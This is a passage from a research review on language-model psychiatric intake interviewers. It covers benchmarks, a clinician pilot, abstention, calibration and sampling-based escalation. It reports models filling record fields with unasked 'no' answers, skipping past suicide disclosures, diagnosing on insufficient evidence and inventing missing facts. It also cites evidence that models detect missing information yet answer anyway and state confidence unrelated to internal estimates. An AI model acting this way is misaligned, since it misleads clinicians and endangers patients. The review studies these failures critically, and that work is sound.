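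The adaptive interviewer also had help that a real intake would not provide, since it saw at every turn which of the ten scored facts were still missing. The form had a similar but smaller advantage, because its designers favoured questions that matched the scored facts. Models from the GPT-4o family chose the questions, played the patients and scored the transcripts, so they may share blind spots. The sessions also covered only four simulated patients. Gui and colleagues treat the numbers as a comparison between strategies, not an estimate of clinical performance.

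### The KAIST interviewer

*Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization* (2026) presents an interviewer that words its own questions. Jung, Vo and colleagues built it at KAIST, a South Korean university, for the half hour or so that psychiatrists there typically have for a first interview.

The system asks a question and checks whether the answer is relevant, clear, new and detailed enough. If it is not, the system asks up to two follow-up questions. If there is time left, it then updates a list of disorders the patient might have, compares the answers with the criteria in DSM-5 (the American diagnostic manual), and plans the next question around what is still missing. It repeats this loop, asking first about the main complaint, then symptoms, then effects on daily life.

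Jung and colleagues ran it on 1,440 simulated patients, covering eight disorders or combinations of disorders and six conversation styles. They measured completeness, the share of a patient's essential items that the interview collected. With patients who talked plainly, completeness reached at least 90% within 30 simulated minutes for most conditions. The exceptions were depression with post-traumatic stress disorder (86%), ADHD (83%) and depression with ADHD (78%).

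The ADHD result shows how adaptive questioning can make an interview worse when the early answers are misleading. These patients talked about exhaustion, guilt over missed deadlines and loneliness, which also fit depression and anxiety, so the system asked more about those conditions and less about ADHD. A fixed form that included ADHD questions would have asked them whatever the patient said first.

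In Jung and colleagues' test, completeness was highest with reserved patients, whereas guarded, terse patients were the hardest in the Johns Hopkins benchmark. Different interview limits may partly explain this. Jung and colleagues' simulated clock counted typing time, so short answers left time for more questions, while Gui and colleagues allowed 20 turns regardless of length. The same kind of patient can therefore be easy in one test and difficult in another. Jung and colleagues consider their completeness figures an upper bound, since real patients are less predictable.

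Nineteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists each reviewed five of the conversations and a dashboard summarising them. On five-point scales, they rated the interview process at 3.96, the technique at 3.84 and the information for diagnosis at 3.69. One compared the system to a first-year resident and another to a first-year psychologist. Eleven praised its structure and coverage. One of them said it covered at least eight of the nine criteria for depression, many of which they had missed in their own first year. Five clinicians found that it missed emotional nuance or did not explore concrete episodes.

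Ten of them preferred that the system cover topics broadly, and nine wanted more depth. They also disagreed about how it should ask about suicide and trauma. Some considered direct questions essential, and one thought patients might admit things to software that they would hide from a doctor. Others wanted the software only to identify the topic and leave the details to a clinician, because it might not be able to handle a patient's reaction.

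### The clinician pilot

Neither study compared the software with clinicians doing the same interviews. Shi and colleagues, from the same Johns Hopkins group as the benchmark, made this comparison in a small pilot. Of 21 people who consented, 12 finished, and six clinicians remained in the comparison after exclusions. Each interviewed one of two simulated patients by text for about 20 minutes. GPT-4o interviewed each patient five times. It was limited to 26 messages with one patient and 29 with the other, the average number that clinicians had sent.

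Shi and colleagues scored the interviews on ten facts: family psychiatric history, employment, housing, relationship status, children, earlier psychiatric treatment, and use of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and other drugs. Each patient also had a safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm, which was scored separately. "Positive facts" in the table are those for which the true answer was yes.

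| | Clinicians (6 sessions) | GPT-4o (10 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facts elicited | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Definite answers that were right | 30 of 30 (100%) | 74 of 78 (94.9%) |
| Answers inferred on topics never raised | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 (50.0%) | 9 of 10 (90.0%) |
| Identified concern characterised in detail | 2 of 3 (66.7%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) |

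In one session, GPT-4o asked about self-harm and whether life felt worth living. The patient said not really, but that they sometimes got tired of everything and weren't going to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration. In six of its ten sessions, it received a disclosure and changed the subject without acknowledging it. A clinician who got a similar deflection from the same patient stayed on the subject for six turns, moving from loss of pleasure to hopelessness and finally to the means of suicide. When the patient found it hard to explain, the clinician asked again.

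Clinicians also got information without asking questions. After one clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, the patient disclosed more than they had in answer to the previous question. About 9% of clinicians' messages contained no question, while every GPT-4o message contained a question.

These numbers are too small to support a general claim about clinicians or language models. GPT-4o's 25 positive facts come from five interviews with each patient, so the two patients had only five different positive facts between them. If clinicians had characterised one concern instead of two, their rate would have been one in three, the same as GPT-4o's. Across all sessions, clinicians identified and characterised the concern in 2 of 6 and GPT-4o in 3 of 10, which is practically the same.

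The conditions were also unusual, since clinicians at Johns Hopkins normally have more than an hour and can see the patient, so 38.9% is weak evidence of how they do in their ordinary work. Clinicians do still miss things. Shi and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which actors played the patients and physicians elicited only about 55% of the information that experts considered important. A newer model might follow up disclosures better than GPT-4o did, or a better instruction might be enough.

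### Is an interview that recovers more facts safer?

It is tempting to conclude from 88% against 38.9% that the software is the safer interviewer. The argument needs several premises:

1. An interview that recovers more of the listed facts gives a fuller picture of the patient.
2. The list includes the facts that reveal danger.
3. Recovering more facts does not take turns away from something more important.
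4. A clinician who reads that a danger exists knows enough to act on it.
5. The record contains only what the patient actually said.

The claim that a longer list of facts gives a fuller picture is reasonable. A clinician who doesn't know about a patient's earlier treatment or heavy drinking may misjudge the patient's risk.

However, the pilot's list does not include the facts that reveal danger. None of its ten items is about a symptom or suicidal thoughts, so an interviewer could score 100% without asking about self-harm. In one of its ten sessions, GPT-4o asked no safety questions.

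The clinician spent six turns, roughly a fifth of a typical interview, on hopelessness and suicide, and the extra facts this produced added nothing to field recovery. Six turns would have been enough to ask about employment, housing, children, alcohol, tobacco and cannabis. When turns are limited, a score that counts only listed facts penalises an interviewer for continuing to ask about a danger, which most psychiatrists would want at that moment.

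Identifying a danger may be enough if a clinician can follow up with the patient. The clinicians in the KAIST study who wanted the software to leave suicide to humans might not mind if it missed a detail. Jung and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the software confirms only that suicidal thoughts are present and a clinician handles the rest. This makes sense in a hospital, where a clinician is nearby, but works less well for a patient at home. Sona's clinicians failed to reach more than half of the people who had triggered an alert, and in such cases they have only the details from the chat. "Tired of everything sometimes" gives a clinician little basis for deciding whether to call again or ask for a welfare check.

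The last premise, that the record contains only what the patient said, fails most clearly. GPT-4o's interviews led to 21 answers on topics that nobody had raised, about two per session. The clinicians' interviews led to five, fewer than one per session. GPT-4o filled in the answer form from both groups' transcripts, so some of these answers may come from the scoring rather than the interviews. But intake software that writes its own summary also does both the interview and the write-up, and the clinician who receives the summary cannot tell which step caused an error.

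### Facts nobody asked about

All the inferred answers in the pilot were negative, such as "no cannabis use", and nearly all were right. Their accuracy offers limited reassurance because only 25 of the 100 facts scored for GPT-4o were positive. Someone who wrote "no" in every field without interviewing anyone would have been right about 75% of the time. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 74% and the clinicians' was 50%.

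The scoring rule contributes to this. The form had an option for "unclear or not addressed", and the clinicians' interviews left half the fields marked that way, compared with 22% for GPT-4o's. The accuracy score counts that option as wrong, even when the interview didn't cover the question, while a guess of "no" is usually right. Shi and colleagues therefore also report precision, which ignores those fields. A developer who optimises for accuracy alone will get a system that answers "no" when information is missing.

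The guesses are right most often when the condition is rare, but that rarity also makes them wrong about the patients who most need an expert. On a form with branching questions, a wrong "no" can also hide follow-up questions. In the pilot, a "no" to an opening question hid four more detailed ones.

A confidence score does not solve the problem of unasked questions. Suppose two patients have given exactly the same answers so far, and the interviewer has not asked about suicide plans. One patient has a plan and the other doesn't, but the software has only the conversation to go on, so it must give both the same score. If 2% of patients with this conversation have a plan, a perfectly calibrated system, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, will be 98% confident that there is none. Out of 100 such patients, it will be right about 98 and wrong about the two who have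 a plan.

In the benchmark by Gui and colleagues, random questioning missed almost half of the facts, yet 98.4% of the answers taken from those interviews were correct. Judged only by the accuracy of the extracted answers, the worst interviewer would look almost the same as the best. In the adaptive depression test, the low-severity patient's standard error fell below 0.3 before any question about suicide, and it would have been just as low if the patient had been planning suicide.

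Only a separate check can find such gaps, by comparing the conversation with a list of topics that every intake must cover. For this check to work, the record has to distinguish between cases that a simple yes-or-no field merges:

| What happened in the interview | What the record should say |
|---|---|
| The patient confirmed it | Present, with the patient's words |
| The patient denied it | Denied, with the question asked |
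| The patient evaded the question or gave conflicting answers | Unresolved |
| The topic never came up | Not asked |

A clinician who reads "no suicidal thoughts" has little reason to ask again. If the record shows "not asked", the clinician knows the question is still open, and the software can ask it or escalate the case. Even a denial does not establish that suicidal thoughts are absent, because some patients disclose them only when asked again. The KAIST dashboard partly provides such a record. It lists important items that the interviewer did not get to, and clicking on any finding shows the patient's statement behind it.

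A list of mandatory topics covers only what its writers thought of, and field recovery has the same limitation. With real patients, a fact that nobody elicited is missing from the software's record and usually from the reference standard too, so it does not count as missed. Simulated patients avoid this problem because their facts are fixed in advance, but a question about anything outside those facts has no correct answer. In the pilot, clinicians asked about matters that the patient descriptions left open, and the simulated patients improvised answers. One described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. Such questions may let an experienced interviewer find what a form would miss, but nobody yet has a good way to score them.

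## When there is enough evidence to judge

An interviewer who knows which topics are still open must still decide whether to keep asking, settle the case or pass it to a clinician. Suppose a patient has felt depressed for five weeks, and nobody has asked about past periods of unusually high energy and little need for sleep. The interviewer needs to ask, because the patient might have bipolar disorder rather than depression, and the answer could help considerably in telling which. Another patient, asked the same question, says there may have been such a time, but they can't really remember and their wife would know. Software can rephrase the question, but it will probably get the same answer. This patient needs a clinician, who can phone the wife, read old records and see the patient again next month.

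*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models in general, between questions that leave out a necessary detail and questions that have no agreed answer. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the model can resolve the problem by asking for the dog's weight. More details would not resolve a question of the second kind. In an intake, the distinction also depends on who is asking the questions, because a clinician can examine the patient, order blood tests and talk to the family. Sometimes the answer is still unclear after that, and someone with the authority to decide has to act under uncertainty.

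### The value of another question

Decision theory has a rule for when to stop asking. For each route the software could choose, such as a routine appointment or a same-day call, it estimates the expected harm. The value of a question is then:

value = expected harm of the best route now − expected harm of the best route once the answer is known

The second term is an average over the possible answers. The software should ask the question when its value outweighs its drawbacks, which include the time it takes the patient and the chance that they give up.

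Suppose 1,000 patients have given similar answers so far, and 40 of them are in acute danger. Suppose also that giving a patient in danger only a routine appointment causes 100 units of harm, and making an unnecessary same-day call causes 5. (These values are invented, and choosing real ones is a separate problem.) Routine appointments for everyone would cause 40 × 100 = 4,000 units of harm, and same-day calls for everyone would cause 960 × 5 = 4,800. Without further information, the software should book routine appointments.

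Now suppose the AI first asks whether the patient has thought about how they would end their life, and 70% of patients in danger say yes, compared with 5% of the others.

| Answer | In danger | Not in danger | Best route | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 28 | 48 | Same-day call | 48 × 5 = 240 |
| No | 12 | 912 | Routine appointment | 12 × 100 = 1,200 |

The total falls from 4,000 to 1,440, so asking the question saves 2.56 units per patient. If asking it adds 0.1 units per patient, the software should ask.

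Under these assumptions, the software should escalate when the probability of danger is above 4.8%. A question about family history that could move a patient from 4% to 4.5% or 3.8% would not change the route, although a psychiatrist may want the answer later. A question also would not change the route for a patient at 30% if the most reassuring answer would only lower the probability to 10%. The software is far less certain about this patient than about the patient at 4%, but it should escalate at once and leave the remaining questions to the clinician.

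Whether there is enough evidence therefore depends on the decision. The same conversation can be enough for a same-day call but not for a diagnosis. The rule also gives due weight to the question about suicide, which an adaptive depression test can skip, because the rule takes into account the harm an answer could prevent.

Applying the rule requires the probability of each answer for this kind of patient, but a language model that writes its own questions has no such statistics. The simple version also evaluates only one question ahead. A remark about how exhausting the past weeks must have been may have no value by itself, but it may make the patient willing to answer the next question honestly.

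### Safe-Psych

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models wait for enough evidence in psychiatry. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and reveals each one in up to five sections: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological examination and other relevant diagnoses. Other benchmarks often present the whole case at once, as *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did with 300 patients from three Chinese centres.

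Two psychiatrists independently read every complete note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. If it did, they named the diagnosis and the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient. If not, they wrote down what was missing. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and diagnosis. These judgements determine the correct action at each step. The model should clarify (ask for more information) before the earliest sufficient section and diagnose from that section on. If the whole note is insufficient, it should abstain at the end.

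The psychiatrists agreed on whether a note contained enough evidence in 90.4% of cases, but most notes were easy to classify. Both called 81% sufficient and 9% insufficient, and they disagreed on the other 10%. Of the notes that at least one of them considered insufficient, they agreed on just under half. Because sufficient notes were so much more common, two measures that correct for chance agreement differ widely. Cohen's kappa was 0.59, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.87. Where both considered a note sufficient, they chose the same section as the earliest with enough evidence in 94.1% of cases. They agreed on the exact diagnostic code in 79.9% and on the broad group of disorders in 89.5%.

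Presacan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, several open models and two trained for medicine. In one condition, a model saw the whole note and an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases. Four of them went through this condition five times, with these average results:

| | Diagnosed when evidence was insufficient | Abstained when evidence was sufficient | Sum |
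|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% | 96.4% |

The sum is useful because a program that abstained at random would score 100%, however often it abstained. Mistral looks much more cautious than GPT-5.4, but by this measure it is hardly better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Med42, one of the medical models, is close to random.

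In the sequential conditions, a diagnosis ended the case and a request for more information brought the next section. When the prompt asked for a diagnosis, most diagnoses came too early. After the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more in about a quarter of the cases that called for it, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral in over half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. But this prompt mentioned only that more information might follow, not that the model could ask for it. A model that gave a diagnosis was following the prompt, so these figures measure default behaviour rather than ability.

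Another prompt instructed the models to diagnose only when they had enough evidence and otherwise to ask questions. They made substantially fewer premature diagnoses and more at the right point, but left many cases undiagnosed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the largest reasoning budget, diagnosed only 23% of the cases with insufficient evidence but abstained on 71% of those with sufficient evidence.

Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made on time. We would expect this if the later sections matter, but the comparison is between different cases, so some of the difference may come from which cases a model tends to answer early.

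### What the benchmark leaves open

The notes come from a single hospital, 77% of the patients are women, and a language model translated the text from Romanian into English. Only about 95 notes count as insufficient, partly because Presacan and colleagues chose the longest of about 6,000 candidates. Ordinary intake conversations probably lack important information far more often. GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, and it also sorted every reply into diagnose, clarify or abstain. Three of the researchers checked its sorting on 149 replies and found good but imperfect agreement.

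The psychiatrists marked the earliest section with enough evidence for a diagnosis after reading the entire note, and hindsight can make early evidence look more conclusive than it was. This makes the benchmark lenient, so a diagnosis that counts as premature here would probably also be premature by a stricter standard. The limitation therefore does not weaken the main finding.

Two other limitations matter more for intake. When a model asked a question, it got the next section of the note whether or not that section answered it, so Safe-Psych tests when to ask but not what to ask. It also measures whether there is enough evidence for a diagnosis, while intake software mostly has to decide where to send the patient. In the published example, a woman arrives as an emergency with agitation, verbal aggression, hallucinations and delusions of persecution. The first section of her note leaves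 the diagnosis open, but it is more than enough to call a psychiatrist.

### Asking and abstaining in other benchmarks

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into consultations in which the model chooses what to ask. The model starts with the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and a simulated patient answers its questions from the full record. Giving models the option to ask reduced their accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering straight away from the same starting facts. In most cases they asked nothing, and when they did ask, repeated or unanswerable questions seemed to distract them. Results improved when a separate step made the model explain and rate its confidence before each decision to ask or answer. The best version was 22.3% more accurate than the one with only the option to ask, and closed about half the accuracy gap between answering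 from the starting facts and answering from the full record. The models tested are now old, but the design shows that a model can fail both in choosing questions and in deciding when to stop asking.

One of the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* is derived from *MediQ*, and on it the models almost never abstained when they should have. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with their earlier versions, and found that the training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models often invented the missing facts. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

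In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key facts from medical exam questions. Human annotators thought that abstaining was right for 77.6% of the altered questions they reviewed. The models abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where annotators thought they should, and 71.4% of the models' abstentions were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models rarely abstain unnecessarily. But if the models had abstained at random, about 77.6% of their abstentions would have been appropriate, so these figures don't show that the models can tell when to abstain. The figures could also come from as few as 49 questions and seven abstentions, which would be too few to show that the models lack this ability.

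### Does failed prompting mean that models cannot tell?

These findings could be taken to show that language models cannot recognise missing evidence. Presacan and colleagues come close to that conclusion, describing a failure to recognise incomplete evidence as a limitation of all the models they tested. Kirichenko and colleagues go further, describing a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, which a better prompt does not resolve.

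The trade-off between premature and missed diagnoses does not show that a model cannot recognise missing evidence. Any imperfect detector makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other when its threshold moves, and so would a junior doctor told to be more careful. A model that could not recognise missing evidence would abstain equally often whether the evidence was sufficient or not. In Safe-Psych, GPT-5.4 abstained on 30% of the insufficient notes and 14% of the sufficient ones, so it did distinguish between them, though poorly.

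Prompts can also reduce one kind of error without adding much of another. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of the questions in two medical exams and allowed five models to abstain. On those questions, the models still picked an answer about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced this to 48%. On the intact questions, four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy with this prompt, though the fifth, Grok 3, lost more. But noticing that no listed answer fits is easier than noticing that a patient has left something out.

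Some evidence also suggests that models detect when information is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning that models wrote before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still answer when it is not. The point at which a model stops asking questions and answers is also easy to change. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes an experiment on logic problems in which the software rejected every answer given before a minimum number of questions. The models then asked more questions than the minimum.

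The evidence supports the conclusion that a model's decision to answer is a poor sign that it has enough information, with or without a cautious prompt, but it does not support the inference as it stands. Whether the model failed to detect the missing information or detected it and answered anyway makes no difference to a patient, but it matters to a developer. If the model did detect it, training or a separate check could use that internal signal even though it never reached the answer.

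Models are more likely to overlook missing context when a question doesn't sound urgent. Handler and colleagues tested the same models on realistic health questions. When a question lacked important context, the models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases if it contained no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% if it sounded urgent. This matters at intake because a patient who never mentions suicidal thoughts because nobody asked will usually seem to be in no danger.

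### Training models to keep asking

Studies that keep the prompt fixed and change the model give better evidence on what prompting can and cannot show. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, a Google-led team (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemini model on interviews with simulated patients. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. Psychiatrists then played 60 patients, each once with the trained model and once with the original; both models had the same prompts and tools.

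The original model ended its interviews after a median of 8 turns, and the trained version after 60. Other psychiatrists, blinded to the version, rated the trained one higher for 46 of the 60 patients. Among 256 simulated patients written to provoke unsafe behaviour, the original under-triaged acute risk in 78 and the trained version in 33. Training can therefore overcome a language model's tendency to stop early, but the study does not show whether this model learned to recognise missing information or only to continue for longer.

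A longer intake does not ensure that the model asks every critical question. In a separate set of 127 simulated intakes, the trained version still left out at least one critical question in 77. Sixty turns is also a lot to ask of a depressed patient typing at home, who can close the window at any time, whereas the psychiatrists playing patients had agreed to take part.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gain in general medicine, where training reduced missed critical questions and missed warning signs by about a third each. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that a strong reward for gathering information may lead a model to ask too many questions, delay action or escalate unnecessarily. It studies this in three artificial tasks (medication refills, acute diagnosis and dosing) in which the best moment to stop can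 be calculated exactly.

With a real patient, nobody can calculate when there is enough evidence to judge, but researchers can check afterwards whether more questions would have helped. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions at once, tests this. When the model commits to a diagnosis, the software stores it, deletes it from the conversation and makes the model keep asking questions, up to a total of 20. Comparing the stored diagnosis with later ones shows how much the extra questions helped.

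A similar test would suit psychiatric intake, but it would check the patient's route instead of a diagnosis. After the software had routed a patient by urgency, a clinician would continue the same conversation and ask more questions. If the answers changed the route, the software had stopped too early. But the clinician also has to decide when to stop, and the Safe-Psych psychiatrists often disagreed about which notes were insufficient even when they had the complete text. Researchers still lack a standard for sufficient evidence that does not depend on one expert's judgment of when to stop.

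## How to detect that an automated judgement is unreliable

A model's decision to answer is a poor sign that it has enough evidence, so a service needs other ways to find the judgements that a clinician should check. Suppose a patient who has been depressed for months writes that the past week was much calmer, that they have finally sorted out their paperwork and that their sister is taking the cat. The software rates the patient low-risk, but a psychiatrist might see someone putting their affairs in order before suicide. Four signals could warn that the rating is unreliable. In this invented case, all four look reassuring:

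| Signal | What it measures | Reading for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number a model gives when asked how sure it is | 95% |
| Sampling agreement | The share of repeated runs on the same case that give the same answer | 20 of 20 |
| Calibrated probability | A score adjusted against past cases, so that about 2% of the patients who score 2% are in danger | 2% |
| Distance from familiar cases | How much the case differs from those on which developers tested the system | Close to hundreds of accounts of recovery |

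### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is often nearly the same whether its answer is right or wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties, including psychiatry. Mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, averaging 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong, but its scores for individual questions varied by about 15 points around those averages. A confidence cut-off that sent most of the wrong answers to a clinician would therefore also send many of the right ones.

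In other medical tests, models' confidence scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, Gemini 2.0 Pro got 32 of 237 questions wrong and gave 30 of those wrong answers a confidence score of 8 or higher. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation of at most 0.124 between confidence and accuracy when models explained radiology reports to patients. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score.

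Newer models are better calibrated on average. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 65% of them right, its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

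Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.060, GPT-5 had 0.063 and GPT-4o had 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for all of medicine can hide a weak specialty. Chance explains part of the error, but not an error as high as 0.141. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would still have an average error of about 0.04 if its answers were spread evenly over three groups.

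ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also found that the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful for escalation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach a calibration error of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. Every patient then gets the same score, as in the earlier example of the suicide plan that nobody asked about, so no cut-off can pick out those in danger. A useful score must also discriminate, which means being lower for wrong judgements than for right ones.

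Instead of asking a model to state its confidence as a number, developers can read off the probability it gave its chosen answer, because a model computes a probability for every candidate word or word fragment (a token) before writing each one. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, this probability had a better (lower) Brier score than stated confidence for every model, though for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.09 against 0.10. But next-word probability is not pre-test probability, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. A clinician needs to know how likely the patient is to have depression, and next-word probability only measures how likely the model is to write "depression".

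A model's internal state may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode a well-calibrated estimate of their own accuracy, but their stated confidence depends on an almost unrelated internal pattern. When the researchers read the internal estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration error fell substantially. A clinic that rents a commercial model usually can't access these internals.

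### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a service can run the same transcript several times and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the case probably needs a clinician, but the model may also give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples.

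Researchers often measure disagreement as semantic entropy, which is higher when the sampled answers differ more in meaning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites its AUC as 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. AUC here is the probability that a random error gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The low figure follows almost from the definition, since identical answers have no entropy, so the more important question is how often self-consistent errors occur.

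Althoubi's own experiment suggests that when a model is wrong, step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, took eight answers per question, and measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. If four of five wrong answers are identical, that probability is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, for example rising from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on difficult science questions. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions they mostly got wrong fell by a factor of 2.7. The tests used mathematics and exam questions, so they don't show how often a model repeats an error about a patient.

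*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) reports a more direct test for depression. The study combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to create 880 automated raters, each of which rated the same 189 interviews. The reference standard was the participant's own score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the suicide question. A score of 10 or more counted as positive.

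Lin tried deferring every participant on whom fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. Among the 71% who remained, the majority's accuracy rose from 78% to 86%, but its sensitivity was 56%, compared with 58% before deferral. On average, 24 people with a positive score remained, and the raters wrongly agreed that about 10 or 11 of them were negative. Deferral removed a larger share of depressed participants (21 of 45 positives, compared with 22 of 104 negatives), which would help a clinic that reviewed the deferred cases. But the remaining negative ratings were not safe to rely on, even though the raters agreed on them.

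Agreement between repeated runs is more useful for choosing between systems. Across Lin's raters, it correlated at 0.76 with how well a rater ranked participants. Consistency among the eight symptom ratings, which developers often report as evidence of quality, correlated at only 0.02 with ranking performance. A model can give consistent ratings for all eight symptoms by basing them on the same wrong overall impression. Lin tested only models with up to 21 billion parameters, without written reasoning, so the largest current models may do better.

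### Sampling until one label wins

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) bases an escalation rule on sampling agreement. Three agents, called Worker, Risk and Legal, examine a text in turn. All three are Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions based on the C-SSRS. Each can label the text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". A label of "safe" or "unsafe" ends the process, while "escalate" passes the text to the next agent or, after Legal, to a clinician.

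Instead of asking the model once, each agent works as follows:

1. All three labels start as candidates.
2. In each round, the agent calls the model once for every remaining candidate and updates the share of calls that returned that label.
3. It computes a margin of error for each share, √(ln(4KT²/δ) / 2T). T is the number of calls made for that label, K is the number of labels (3), and δ is the accepted probability of a sampling error.
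4. It eliminates a label if that label's share plus its margin is below the leader's share minus the leader's margin.
5. If one label remains, the agent returns it. If the budget of calls runs out first, the agent returns "escalate".

How many calls this takes depends on Δ, the gap between the probabilities of the model's most frequent label and the runner-up. To compare the leader with one rival, count each call as +1 if it returns the leader, −1 if it returns the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected average is at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that after n calls the average is zero or below with probability at most e^(−nΔ²/2). With two rivals, the probability that either catches up is at most twice that. Setting 2e^(−nΔ²/2) equal to δ gives:

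n = 2 ln(2/δ) / Δ²

For a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 2 × 3.69 / 0.25, or about 30 samples per label. Karnam and Joshi count 90 calls because their method samples each label separately, although every call contains information about all three. They derive the formula from a different inequality, and their proof loses a factor of two, but the formula is correct for three labels.

However, it assumes that the agent looks at the results only once, at the end. The agent looks after every round, and each look is another chance to be misled, so the margins have to be wider. After 30 calls per label, the margin is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a single look. Even if the model gives the same label every time, the agent needs 24 calls per label, or 72 in total, to eliminate the others. This explains why the agent escalated every text in the experiments when its budget was 10 or 50, and why 75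 was the first budget that worked. With a budget of 100, the leading label needs to be ahead by more than about 0.8, so the agent would usually run out of budget on a text with a gap of 0.5.

### What more sampling changed

Karnam and Joshi tested the method on 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm from AEGIS 2.0, a safety benchmark, and on 250 Reddit posts. They counted posts from the forum SuicideWatch as unsafe and posts from four other mental health forums as safe. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and exclude escalated texts, except in the row that counts them.

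| | One call | Three agents, one call each | Adaptive sampling, budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS: safe responses labelled unsafe | 7 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 42 |
| AEGIS: unsafe responses labelled safe | 32 of 113 | 33 of 114 | 32 of 113 |
| AEGIS: responses escalated to a clinician | 4 of 161 | 3 of 161 | 6 of 161 |
| SuicideWatch posts labelled safe | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

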